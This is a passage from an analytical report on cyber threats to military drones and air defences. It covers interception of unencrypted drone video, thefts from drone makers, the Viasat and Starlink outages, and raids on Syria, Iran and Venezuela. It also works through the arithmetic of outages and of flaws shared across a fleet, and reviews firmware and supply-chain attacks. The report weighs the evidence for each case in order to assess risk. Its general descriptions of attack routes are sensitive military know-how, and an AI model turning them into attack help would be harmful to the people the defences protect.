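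He suggested several other explanations. The program might have been on the laptops for unrelated reasons, while the militants used other commercial equipment or a stolen military receiver. Or the military might have relayed the video over a satellite internet connection, where somebody looking for pornography found it by accident. That would have been more serious, because the same connection could also have carried email, passwords and orders.

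Reporters also disagreed about which signal the militants intercepted. CBS News said it came from a satellite, while Wired's defence blog said it was the drone's direct transmission to the ground. A weak direct signal would not have been much protection. By the Columbia post's calculation, a drone at 1,500 metres over flat land is in direct view of receivers almost 140 kilometres away, and a good antenna can make up for low power.

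Graham accepted that the story might be broadly right. Officials from the US, which owned the video, confirmed that militants had captured it, but how they did so remains uncertain. The right fix depends on the method, because encrypting the drone's direct link would not protect a copy of the video relayed unencrypted over the internet.

### Israeli drones: a deadly ambush and a spying ally

In 1997 the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah killed 12 Israeli commandos in an ambush. The Intercept's *Israeli Drone Feeds Hacked By British and American Intelligence* (2016) reports that Hezbollah planned the ambush after intercepting unencrypted video from an Israeli drone. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, claimed this publicly in 2010, so part of the evidence is an attacker's boast. But the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman told The Intercept that the revelation caused a scandal and led the army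 and the drone industry to put significant effort into encryption, which suggests that they took it seriously.

To prepare an ambush, Hezbollah had to know in advance where the commandos would go. The video was useful because it showed what Israel was interested in, and that kind of information can stay useful for days. If the account is right, 12 people died because the video was compromised, even though every drone worked normally.

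Israel's allies intercepted signals from its drones despite encryption. The Intercept's article used files from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, to describe a secret program called Anarchist. From a mountaintop in Cyprus, the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ worked with the NSA to collect the signals. GCHQ analysts had first collected encrypted video there in 1998. The files include 20 still pictures from 2009 and 2010, some of which appear to show drones carrying missiles when Israel would not admit to having armed drones.

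The files are better evidence than most attackers' claims, because GCHQ wrote them for its own staff and so had less reason to exaggerate. They also describe the program's limits. Many pictures were grainy or showed only sky. Israel had scrambled much of the video with a method similar to the one used for pay television. Analysts could recover single frames with free software, but descrambling the video in near real time took considerable computing power. An armed group trying to dodge a drone would have gained little from frames that arrived late. But Britain and the United States wanted to know what Israel was flying, what it might export and whether it was about to strike Iran, and a single frame could be enough to answer some of those questions.

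The Cambridge researcher Markus Kuhn's 1994 work on pay-television scrambling turned out to be useful against these aircraft. In *Israeli UAV descrambling with AntiSky*, he recalls an anonymous hint that the work was still surprisingly relevant. Dobbing's *‘Anarchist’ hacks Israeli drones* reports that The Times of Israel quoted a security source who called the disclosure "the worst leak in the history of Israeli intelligence".

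### Two cases from Creech Air Force Base

The virus at Creech in 2011 is weaker evidence of theft than its fame suggests. Shachtman reported in *Computer Virus Hits U.S. Drone Fleet* (Wired) that it was recording the keystrokes of Predator and Reaper crews and that repeated attempts to remove it had failed. Keystrokes can include passwords and messages, but he found no confirmed case of classified information reaching an outsider. A source told Wired, "We think it's benign. But we just don't know," according to *Virus hits US drone fleet* (2011).

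The Air Force said it had found the malware on September 15 on ground computers separate from the system pilots used to fly the aircraft. *US Air Force calls drone fleet virus a 'nuisance'* (2011), an AFP report, quotes the Air Force's assurance that control of the drones "was never in question". That assurance covers takeover, but not whether anyone received the recorded keystrokes. Wired reported that the virus had spread on removable drives, which crews used to load maps and move mission videos between computers.

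The base also did not report the infection for at least two weeks. Shachtman reports in *Get Hacked, Don't Tell* (2011) that the Air Force's own network defenders learned of it from his article. If the virus had been sending out passwords, the adversary could have used them throughout that time, because nobody outside the base knew to change them.

The second case was a confirmed theft. In June 2018 analysts at the security company Recorded Future found a hacker trying to sell documents about the MQ-9 Reaper. Recorded Future's *Military Reaper Drone Documents Leaked on the Dark Web* reports that the analysts contacted the seller and confirmed that the documents were genuine. The hacker had taken maintenance course books and a list of airmen from the computer of a captain at Creech who had recently completed a course in computer security. The hacker got in through a home router without a proper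 password.

None of the documents was classified, but Recorded Future argued that the course books could still help an adversary assess the aircraft's abilities and weaknesses. That is plausible, although a maintenance course would not by itself provide a method of attack. The list of airmen may have been more useful, since a foreign intelligence service could use it to choose people to deceive, bribe or threaten. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Weekly Roundup 7/16/18* (2018) notes that the theft did not appear to be the work of a foreign power, but the hacker was offering the documents to anyone who would pay, so a foreign power could have bought them.

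### Breaches of drone makers

Spies can learn about a drone by targeting its manufacturer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base* finds that hackers linked to Russia have concentrated on organisations that work with drones, sometimes using lures that imitate those organisations' products. According to Resilience Media, Google's analysts found that spies were trying to steal research and learn how new weapons are designed and used.

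In July 2025 two Ukrainian volunteer groups said they had hacked Gaskar, a Russian drone maker. The Record's *Ukraine-aligned hackers claim cyberattack on major Russian drone supplier* (2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency confirmed it took part and said Ukraine's defence forces had received drone designs, source code and employee records. The hackers claimed 47 terabytes of technical data, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian hackers paralyze operations of major Russian drone manufacturer*. They also claimed to have destroyed data and predicted that thousands of drones would not reach the front soon.

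Gaskar acknowledged only an attempted attack and said it was working normally. The Record could not verify the hackers' claims, and the intelligence agency's confirmation is not independent because the agency took part. The hackers published samples, including what they said were scans of employees' passports. These are some evidence that they got in, but not that they obtained a complete design or stopped production. A factory with good backups could recover from the deletion, though Ukraine would still have the copies.

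TechNadu's *Ukrainian Hackers Target Russian Drone Maker ‘Gaskar Group’ in Major Cyberattack* reports that the hackers also disclosed employees' home addresses and information about their families. This information can still be used to harm people after the company replaces its drone designs, and the relatives had no part in building weapons.

The evidence is weaker for a theft from the Russian factory at Alabuga that makes Shahed strike drones. DSnews.ua's *Учасники повстанського руху на території РФ викрали дані із виробництва "Шахедів"* (2026) reports that a resistance group inside Russia entered the plant and took information from its servers. Without samples checked by an independent expert, this remains the attacker's claim.

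Ukrainian suppliers face similar attacks. 24 Канал's *Хакери атакують ланцюг поставок дронів для України* (2026) describes how a group called GhostShell has posed as a maker of interceptor drones since February 2026 to infect computers at defence and procurement organisations. The article warns that stolen designs or settings could help Russia develop countermeasures quickly, but it does not identify any stolen design. It notes that the choice of victims points to Russia, while superficial clues such as a document's language are easy to fake.

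The most recent case caused disruption, but there is no public evidence of theft. In late October 2026 the German company Quantum Systems detected intruders in its network. Militarnyi's *Cyberattack on Quantum Systems* (2026) reports that they had disguised malicious code as an update to the flight-planning software for the company's Vector reconnaissance drones, which Ukraine and the German armed forces (the Bundeswehr) use. The false update reached servers belonging to the Bundeswehr and other customers before an inspection found it, but it did not reach the drones.

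Quantum Systems said the attack had posed no risk to the people using its drones, but the Bundeswehr temporarily grounded all its drones from the company. Kommersant's *Хакеры взломали производителя дронов для Бундесвера и ВСУ Quantum Systems* (2026) reports that the authorities had not identified the attackers. LKZ's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Quantum* (2026) reports that German prosecutors have opened an investigation. Intruders who could place a file on an internal server may also have been able to copy files from it. Until investigators rule that out, customers should treat any plans, passwords or software stored there as possibly stolen.

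### Is theft the mild harm?

Theft is arguably less harmful than takeover, because the owner keeps the machine and can finish the mission. Much of what spies collect is out of date, incomplete or too large to use, and building from a stolen design requires a factory, materials and skill. Iran had an entire RQ-170 to study and still took years to fly a drone modelled on it. Many thefts cause no harm that the owner can identify.

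Theft can go unnoticed, has lasting effects, and makes other attacks easier. An owner who does not know about a theft keeps using the same routes and passwords, which the loss of a drone might have prompted them to change. In one of the tests GAO reviewed, testers copied 100 gigabytes of data that they could have kept long after the owner repaired the flaw that let them in.

Both arguments are right about different kinds of data. An hour of video of an empty road is nearly worthless, but video of the place where commandos will land that week could be deadlier than hijacking an unarmed drone. It makes more sense to judge a theft by the worst thing the adversary could realistically do with the data before it expires than by the amount stolen. By that standard, one current password may matter more than 47 terabytes of old files. An estimate of what the adversary could do should also allow for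 what they still lack, such as a transmitter, a way to install altered firmware or troops close enough to act.

### Severity of a theft

Theft injures people only when an adversary acts on what it stole, but the ambush in Lebanon suggests that this can kill a dozen people. Those at risk include drone crews, employees and their families, as well as the troops shown in the video. A mission lost to theft can be hard to recognise. A raid that finds an empty house may look like the result of bad intelligence when the occupants had watched it coming on stolen video. The owner's response can also stop missions, as it did when the Bundeswehr grounded its drones.

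One stolen video feed shows what one drone sees, but the missing encryption exposed many aircraft at once, and a stolen design affects every machine built to it. The harm lasts as long as the data stays useful. Owners can shorten that time by changing stolen passwords and routes, but they cannot undo the theft of a blueprint.

Theft ranks worst for how long it goes unnoticed. The United States needed a captured laptop to confirm that militants were watching its drones' video, and British and American collection of Israeli video became public 18 years after it began. Theft also ranks high for the further attacks it makes possible, especially when the adversary obtains valid passwords, keys or source code.

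Data theft usually carries a low risk of escalation, because governments expect to be spied on and do it themselves. Publishing the home addresses of weapons engineers is more provocative, particularly when people are already attacking drone factories. 24 Канал reported that in June 2026 attackers threw petrol bombs at a French plant owned by Delair, which supplies drones to Ukraine. Spying can occasionally give warning of a war. One reason GCHQ gave for watching armed Israeli drones was early warning of a strike on Iran.

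## Defences disabled when they are needed

An adversary can use stolen plans to find the part of an air defence that is easiest to disable. The defence can then fail even if no radar or launcher is destroyed. Radio noise can blind its sensors, false data can show operators aircraft that do not exist, and a lost link can cut the launcher off from the command post. A control station can freeze, or the owner may ground the interceptors after finding suspicious software in them. Even a working defence is of little use if its operators no longer trust their screens. Most of the harm comes from the attack that gets through, so an assessor has to consider the outage and the attack together.

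### From detection to interception

In a hypothetical automated system that defends an airfield against drones and missiles, a radar detects an approaching object. A command post combines successive readings into a track, an estimate of the object's position and path. Software checks the track against flight plans and identification signals to assess whether the object is hostile, then assigns a launcher. An operator watches and can stop the engagement. The launcher fires an interceptor, which needs updates on the target's position until its own seeker can find the target.

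| Step | Failure without physical damage | What the crew may see | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Jamming hides the object, or altered software discards its echo | Noise, or an empty sky | No warning |
| Tracking | False readings create a track or shift a real one | Too many targets, or one in the wrong place | Interceptors miss or run out |
| Identification | Software labels a hostile object friendly, or the reverse | A clear but wrong label | The attacker passes, or the defence fires at its own side |
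| Decision | The command post freezes or loses its links | A still picture or an error message | The launcher waits for an order |
| Launch | The launcher rejects the order, or the owner has grounded the interceptors | A fault report | The crew watches a target it cannot engage |
| Guidance | Position updates stop or contain errors | A normal launch, then a miss | The crew may blame the interceptor |

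False tracks can be dangerous even when no attack is coming. In 2021, false position data made NATO warships appear to be entering Russia's main naval base in occupied Crimea when they were elsewhere (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, *Self-Healing by design*, 2026). Mistaken identification has already killed people without an adversary's interference. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries mistook a British jet and an American jet for incoming missiles and shot both down, killing three airmen.

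If an interception needs every step to work, and the steps fail independently, its chance of success is the product of the steps' individual chances. Six steps that each work 98 percent of the time give about 89 percent. If an adversary cuts any one of them to 50 percent, the chance of interception falls to about 45 percent. A second radar or launcher helps because it gives the defence another way to complete its step, but it helps much less if both depend on the same link.

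### Why timing matters

A rough estimate of what an outage costs is:

extra hits = weapons arriving during the outage × fall in the interception rate

Suppose a defence normally stops 80 percent of incoming drones, and an outage cuts this to 20 percent for an hour. The outage causes no extra hits if no drones come during that hour, but if 40 come, 24 more get through than normally would.

Accidental outages happen at random, mostly in quiet hours, but an adversary can time an outage for when the defences are needed. Louise Marie Hurel argues in *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, that a large cyber operation risks exposing the weaknesses that gave the attacker access. An adversary who expects to use a weakness only once will probably save it for an important attack. The average harm from past accidents is therefore a poor guide to the severity of a hostile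 outage.

Even a short freeze of the command post can prevent the crew from engaging a fast drone. A drone that radar detects 30 kilometres away arrives in ten minutes at 180 kilometres an hour, but in under four minutes at 500. If the command post freezes for four minutes after detection, the crew still has time to engage the slower drone, but the faster one has already arrived.

### Failures that look like normal operation

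When its screen goes blank, a crew knows it has a problem and can call for fighters, ask a neighbouring battery to cover its sector or warn people to take shelter. It has no reason to do any of this when the screen looks normal.

The clearest example involved no attacker. On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery was switched on and covering the area, but it did not fire. GAO's investigation the following year traced the failure to a rounding error. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, and its stored value for a tenth was wrong by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second:

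3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The radar had picked up the missile, but the computer searched for it in the wrong part of the sky, found nothing and treated the detection as false. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error. The Army had warned crews that very long running times could cause trouble, but had not specified how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the strike.

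An intruder who could alter such software might produce the same effect deliberately. This would be much harder than jamming, because the intruder would need access to the system and detailed knowledge of it, and would have to keep everything else looking normal. Silent failure is therefore probably rarer than a visible outage, but worse when it happens.

Finner and her co-authors at the Dutch research organisation TNO want systems to measure continuously whether they behave as their designers intended and to summarise the result as a "health state". This would help only if the system measured the right thing, since the Patriot at Dhahran would have passed a check of whether its computer was running.

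After one silent failure, operators may also doubt correct information. They may hold fire to confirm a real target by telephone, even though they don't have time for the call.

### The Viasat attack of 2022

The best-documented wartime case disabled communications rather than a weapon. On February 24, 2022, in the first hours of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite internet modems across Europe went offline. According to the American company Viasat's own incident report, *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), intruders entered the modems' management network and sent commands that overwrote data in the modems' memory. The satellite was unharmed. The attack hit most of the active modems in Ukraine on the consumer part of the network, but not the government users Viasat served directly.

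A second attack hindered recovery. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports a 2023 talk in which Mark Colaluca, Viasat's head of information security, said the intruders had flooded the network with requests, which kept customers from getting their modems back online. He said 40,000 to 45,000 modems went offline and thousands of them never worked again.

The outage lasted longer for some customers than for others. Viasat said it had largely stabilised the network within hours and fully within several days. But some customers needed new modems, and the company had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March. In Germany, 5,800 wind turbines lost their satellite connection. They kept generating electricity under their own control systems, but their maker could not monitor them remotely.

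Viasat's account also changed. In March 2022 the company said it had no evidence that the intruders had used its software update process. In 2023 Colaluca said the intruders had reached a server that delivered updates and used it to send the modems a wiper, a program that destroys data.

The evidence for who did it is strong for a case of this kind. The United States, the European Union and others blamed Russia in May 2022, after months of work on attribution, according to an NSA official. American and European officials said the purpose was to disrupt the communications of Ukraine's government and armed forces.

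It is much less clear how far the attack succeeded. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a legal case summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, cites a Reuters report in which a Ukrainian official spoke of a "huge loss in communications". The official, Victor Zhora, later told the journalist Kim Zetter that people had misunderstood him and that the armed forces relied mainly on landlines, with the satellite service as a backup. The number of dead modems is evidence of the attack's size, but not that Ukraine lost a position or a battle because of it.

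### Syria in 2007

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a building in eastern Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. Syria's air defences did not stop them. There is little public evidence that a hacker had switched the defences off, although writers on cyber warfare often present the raid as the first time this happened.

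That autumn the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, citing American sources, reported that Israel had jammed and bombed a radar site near the Turkish border and had also penetrated Syria's air defence network. Its reporters compared the method with Suter, an American program that uses aircraft to enter such networks through the enemy's own antennas. In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* described speculation that a hidden switch in the radar's microchips had disabled it. In *Cyber War* (2010), Richard Clarke and Robert Knake wrote that Syrian operators saw an empty sky while the bombers flew overhead, and offered several possible explanations.

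These explanations differ so much that at least some of the writers were probably inferring the method from the result. Israel acknowledged the raid in 2018 but did not confirm any cyberattack. If Israel bombed and jammed a border radar, that could explain much of the gap in Syria's defences without any network intrusion. The raid is well established and electronic attack is plausible, but the network attack remains an unproved claim from anonymous sources.

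### Iran in 2025 and 2026

American officials have been more open about Iran. In June 2025 US forces bombed nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed that US Cyber Command had supported the strike, but DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command supports strikes on Iran’s nuclear facilities* (2025) reports that officials gave few details.

The following year, The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* cited several unnamed officials who said that attacking a separate military system connected to the three sites had helped prevent Iran from launching missiles at American aircraft. The operators hit a single point on that system's network, such as a router or server, so they did not have to break into a system inside a fortified site. One source said that military systems depend on many components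 all working, a weakness shared by the chain from detection to interception.

This claim comes from the attacker, mostly through anonymous officials. It is credible because the officials knew of a classified operation and Caine had confirmed part of it, but they could not easily have separated the cyberattack's effect from that of other factors. RUSI's *Control, Alt, Influence* notes that Israel and the United States had already severely degraded Iran's air defences in 2024 and 2025. The bombers were stealth aircraft, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among ‘First Movers’ in Strikes Against Iran* reports that US electronic warfare units also helped protect them. Caine said after the raid that Iran's missile systems did not appear to have detected the aircraft. If stealth alone accounted for that, the cyberattack may have been a precaution.

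The second case has a named source. American and Israeli forces began a much larger bombing campaign on February 28, 2026. According to Matishak's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*, Caine said two days later that space and cyber operations had "effectively disrupted communications and sensor networks" and left Iran unable to see, coordinate or respond effectively. His statement is good evidence that the United States carried out such operations, but weak evidence of how well they worked, because a wartime commander has reasons to make the enemy look helpless. Iran still retaliated, so it had kept some ability to respond. According to RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, more information may show whether cyber operations are useful mainly at the start of a campaign or can also sustain the effects of bombing.

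### Venezuela in January 2026

On January 3, 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Caine said that Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had layered "different effects" to clear a path for the aircraft. President Trump said the city's lights had gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have", and many reports concluded that hackers had caused a blackout.

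CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes photographs and videos of bullet holes, fires and wrecked equipment at three electricity substations. Experts who reviewed them thought this damage could explain the outages on its own. A Venezuelan engineer told CyberScoop that the affected areas lost power for a couple of hours, and that an outage caused by a cyberattack alone would have lasted only minutes. The Pentagon has not confirmed that a cyberattack cut the power.

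The blackout has drawn attention away from the air defences, which mattered more for the helicopters. SecurityWeek cites a New York Times report that the US military used cyberattacks to interfere with air defence radar. But Hurel notes that American aircraft may also have jammed the defences, and that outsiders don't know how many of Venezuela's Russian and Chinese systems worked. She thinks jamming or bombs could have disabled the defences whether or not the city had power.

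The defenders in all these raids faced a much stronger opponent, and some of their equipment was already damaged or in doubtful condition. Erica Lonergan, a former director of a congressional commission on cyber policy, told The Record that she would not generalise from Iran and Venezuela to a conflict with a country like China.

### Losing a shared satellite link

In August 2025 a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats adrift off California for almost an hour. This account comes from Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter. Starlink had also performed poorly in tests that April when the Navy tried to control several vehicles at once, although the Navy also blamed two other companies'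 equipment in its report.

The boats were on a test, so the outage did little harm. If they had drifted for an hour during a battle, the Navy could have lost all of them. Bryan Clark, a specialist in autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, argues that Starlink is still worth the risk because it is cheap and available almost everywhere. His argument is reasonable for boats that can wait for the link to return, but less convincing for a defence that must respond within minutes.

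The same accident can matter more in wartime. On July 24, 2025, a software failure at SpaceX interrupted Starlink for about two and a half hours, including along the Ukrainian front. Ukraine's drone commander said units had flown combat missions without video.

In October 2026 Ukraine again lost part of its Starlink service, this time because of a deliberate restriction on Starshield, the military version. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) explains that SpaceX had introduced speed limits early in the year to stop Russian drones from using Starlink terminals, and that Ukraine's terminals had kept working through their Starshield access. On October 14 Ukraine's own drones began losing their connections above 160 kilometres an hour. The limit fell to 60–80 kilometres an hour the next day and rose again the day after that.

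Ukraine received no warning that SpaceX would limit Starlink operations, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). One corps said that its drones had lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds at speeds of only 110–120 kilometres an hour, and that units had cancelled missions. At those speeds, a drone flies between 300 and 670 metres before contact returns.

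Reports disagree about who decided to restrict Ukraine's satellite access. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites sources who trace the decision to the Trump administration, whereas CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributes it to Musk. Neither account describes a hack, and the United States is not Ukraine's adversary, so the restriction does not count as a compromise. But the drones lost their links just as they would have in an attack.

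*Ukraine regains critical Starlink service after restrictions disrupt drone operations* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that Ukraine said the service was stable again by October 24. In the meantime, the share of Russian jet-powered drones that Ukraine shot down fell from 77 to about 74 percent, according to Institute for the Study of War calculations reported in The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026).

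The three-point fall in the interception rate meant that the number of drones getting through rose from 23 to 26 in every hundred, an increase of about 13 percent. The restriction may not have caused all of the increase, since Russian tactics and the weather also affect interception over ten days. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) put more emphasis on Ukraine's progress.

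Even a small fall in the interception rate matters in a heavy bombardment. *Starshield speed restrictions hamper Ukraine’s efforts to protect energy infrastructure* (Мирний, 2026) reports that the restrictions were still causing trouble in mid-November, and that Russia had launched more than 2,300 attack drones in one week. At that rate of attack, a fall of three percentage points in interception would let about 70 more drones through each week.

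### Cyber testing of American missile defence

The US missile defence system has many more parts than the hypothetical airfield defence. It links seven weapon systems to radars and satellites through a command network called C2BMC, which passes tracks between them, directs some of the radars and helps commanders plan. DOT&E reported for fiscal 2025 that the system gives attackers many possible targets, and that nobody had yet rigorously tested the whole system against cyberattack in realistic conditions.

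The Missile Defense Agency ran two radar tests that year. DOT&E observed the first, in October 2024, which also covered the command network, but not the second, in July 2025. Also that July, the Space Force tested an early-warning radar at Fylingdales in England for weaknesses that an insider, or someone close to the system, could exploit. DOT&E did not observe that test either.

None of these tests could show whether a false track from one radar would cause a distant launcher to waste interceptors. DOT&E wants regular tests that combine several parts of the system, the crews who would operate them and validated simulations. The Missile Defense Agency has struggled to hold tests on that scale because other tests ran late, equipment was unavailable and some parts could not be tested as configured. It has also stopped funding a digital simulation of the whole system that DOT&E considers necessary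 for fully assessing the system's effectiveness.

The system performed well in combat in 2025, when American ships, radars and interceptors helped defend Israel against Iranian missiles. This is strong evidence that its parts can work together under fire, but not that they can withstand a cyberattack, because there is no public evidence that Iran seriously tried one.

### How severe is a disabled defence?

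The potential for injury depends on what the disabled defence was meant to stop. An outage over an empty range hurts nobody. At Dhahran, 28 people died when a single engagement failed. If the defence was meant to stop a nuclear missile, the deaths could far exceed those from any hijacked drone. The mission loss is close to total while the outage lasts, because stopping attacks is the defence's only purpose.

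The number of machines affected depends on where the adversary attacks. Jamming may blind one radar, but a fault in a command network or a shared satellite service can affect every unit that relies on it. An adversary who reaches the maintenance network could disable many launchers with one false update.

A short outage can be severe. American forces hit all three Iranian nuclear sites in less than half an hour, so a longer failure of the air defences would have added little to the harm. Attackers can also make a temporary failure permanent by bombing the radars while they are out of action. Crews usually notice jamming or a frozen screen within seconds, but if the defences fail with no visible sign, they may not find out until the attack hits.

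Compromised defences carry a higher risk of escalation than most other compromised systems. A government that finds an intruder in its air defences may conclude that bombers are on the way, as they were in Iran and Venezuela. An intruder in an early-warning radar is even more dangerous, because a nuclear power that suddenly loses the ability to detect incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide whether the cause is a fault, a spy or the start of an attack.

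## Attacks on AI models, updates and shared parts that affect many machines

One false update can disable many launchers because they all accept software from the same source. Drones, robot boats and ground vehicles can also share components, control programs, radio networks and copies of one AI model. Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when many machines fail at once because of something they share. An adversary who finds a weakness in a shared part may have to break in only once to affect many machines.

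### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose a force has 100 drones, and an adversary has a 1 percent chance of compromising each one during a campaign. On average, the force will lose one drone (100 × 0.01 = 1). The average is the same whether each drone has its own flaw or all share one, but the worst cases are very different.

If the flaws are independent, the chance of losing exactly *k* drones is:

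C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100 − *k*)

Here C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* drones from 100. Adding the results for ten or more drones gives a probability of about 0.000000076, or one in 13 million. If all the drones share a single flaw, the force loses either none or all of them, and the chance of losing all 100 is 1 percent.

| Source of the risk | Average loss | Chance of losing ten or more | Chance of losing all 100 |
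|---|---|---|---|
| Independent flaws | 1 drone | 1 in 13 million | Practically zero |
| One tenth of the risk shared, the rest independent | 1 drone | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two halves of the fleet, each with its own shared flaw | 1 drone | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One flaw shared by the whole fleet | 1 drone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Even a little sharing makes a large loss much more likely. Splitting the fleet between two unrelated programs makes a total loss 100 times less likely, but it doubles the chance of losing at least half the drones, because the adversary can look for a flaw in either program.

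An owner who judged by past losses would think the more dangerous fleet, the one with a shared flaw, was safer. That fleet would get through the campaign without losing a drone 99 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for a fleet with independent flaws.

The 1 percent is an assumption, and sharing can raise or lower it. One update server is easier to guard than 100 separate computers, and common software lets the owner repair every drone in a night. But an adversary will work much harder to find a flaw that affects the whole fleet.

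Common-cause failures also happen without an adversary. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Washington research institute CNAS, describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computer systems all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had not revealed how the software would react to the date line. Having more than one F-22 offered no protection because each had the same fault and met the same conditions.

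### Update servers

A well-designed machine checks an update's digital signature before installing it. The maker creates the signature with a secret key, and the check fails if anyone changes the file afterwards. This protects against an intruder who breaks into only the server that distributes updates, but not against one who steals the key or alters the software before the maker signs it.

In 2020, intruders whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into a network-management program made by the American software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed the signed update. The intruders then exploited about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The number of machines that receive a bad update therefore indicates the possible extent of the harm, but the actual harm may be much smaller.

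The closest public case involving military drones is an attack in July 2025 on Russian Hackers for the Front, a volunteer group that modifies Chinese DJI drones for the Russian military. Its "1001" firmware removes the maker's flight limits, hides the drone from some detectors and makes it more resistant to GPS spoofing. To control access, the group distributed the firmware only through service centres with special laptops connected to its servers. This helped keep the firmware secret, but it also meant an attack on the servers could stop the whole service.

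Shakirov reports in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that the attackers got into the servers, displayed a false message on the terminals and then shut the servers down. The firmware's developers told their service centres to disconnect the terminals. They called the risk of malicious code in the firmware "extremely low", according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. They later said they had checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. That check would have missed earlier tampering if the intruder had been in the servers for more than a week.

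The developers' admission is good evidence of the intrusion, but the size of the network is less certain. They claimed 100,000 modified drones in August 2024, 200,000 in March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May. The drone analyst Sam Bendett considered an earlier figure impossible to verify. Shakirov found the numbers plausible because each of about 400 centres would have to modify only one or two drones a day.

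At that rate, every day without the terminals would have delayed the modification of 500 to 560 drones. This is an upper estimate of the harm, because the centres could catch up later and other firmware existed. The Record later described the disruption as brief. If the attackers had replaced the firmware and gone unnoticed for a week, their version could have reached about 3,500 newly modified drones. There is no evidence that they did, and nobody had claimed responsibility when these accounts appeared.

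Accounts differ on the harm done by a February 2024 attack on COS Project, another Russian volunteer effort, which made firmware for drone controllers and monitors. Shakirov reports that users could not update their controllers through its servers, apparently because someone had flooded the servers with traffic. Ukraine's military intelligence claimed much more, according to Kyiv Post, saying that servers for telling friend from foe had stopped working and the Russian military had lost access to its drones. A drone that cannot get an update usually still flies, so the larger claim needs evidence that the drones depended on those servers during a mission, and none is public.

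### Components, control programs and swarms

Suppliers can introduce a common flaw long before a drone reaches the front. Competing makers may use the same camera module or radio chip, so a force that buys from three companies may still have the same flaw in all its drones. Ground-control programs such as Mission Planner and QGroundControl, which Rout and Kumar list, cause the same problem because people use them with drones of many makes. Rout and Kumar also cite studies of ROS, widely used software that connects a robot's parts, which found that intruders could publish false data or block a component. The Norwegian researchers caused similar trouble inside their ground vehicle, Tor.

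An adversary can also tamper with the hardware. In September 2024 thousands of Hezbollah pagers exploded within minutes of one another because Israel had hidden explosives in them before delivery. Khomenko, in *Russian Soldiers Killed by Rigged Fiber-Optic Cables Intended for FPV Drones*, relays a Russian Telegram channel's claim that booby-trapped spools of drone cable killed at least two Russian servicemen. One Telegram channel is weak evidence, but the method would work against drones that have no radio link to jam or take over.

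Drones in a swarm also share information in flight, and each adjusts its course to its neighbours, so one false position can affect drones that the adversary did not attack directly. *SwarmFuzz* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) simulated false GPS signals against one member of a swarm and searched for cases in which a different member then hit an obstacle. It found such a case in 48.8 percent of attempts on average, and larger swarms were more vulnerable. The result comes from simulations of one popular control algorithm, and the search relied on knowing that algorithm in advance. An adversary facing an unfamiliar swarm would first have to learn how it behaves.

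### Malware waiting for a captor

A force that reuses captured drones relies on equipment from its enemy, which it should not trust. In 2025 Russian soldiers reported that captured Ukrainian drones contained malicious software meant for anyone who tried to reuse them. According to dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses*, the soldiers were reprogramming small attack drones that Russian jamming had brought down. They said the viruses damaged their computers and could reveal where Russian drone operators were.

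*Ukraine's Trojan Horse Drones* (McNabb, 2025) describes three versions of the malware. The simplest burns out a USB port when someone connects the drone to a computer. Another blocks new firmware, which makes the drone useless to its captor. The most advanced stays hidden until the captor flies the drone, then reveals the operator's position or lets Ukraine take control.

The public evidence is thin. A Euromaidan Press summary of a *Forbes* article traces the reports to a video on social media and a Reddit post. Ukraine has reason to encourage the story even if only a few drones carry such software, because captors who believe it would have to inspect every drone. The claim about damaged ports is plausible and easy for a captor to check. The claim about taking control needs stronger evidence, because Ukraine would need a working radio link to the drone after the Russians reprogrammed it.

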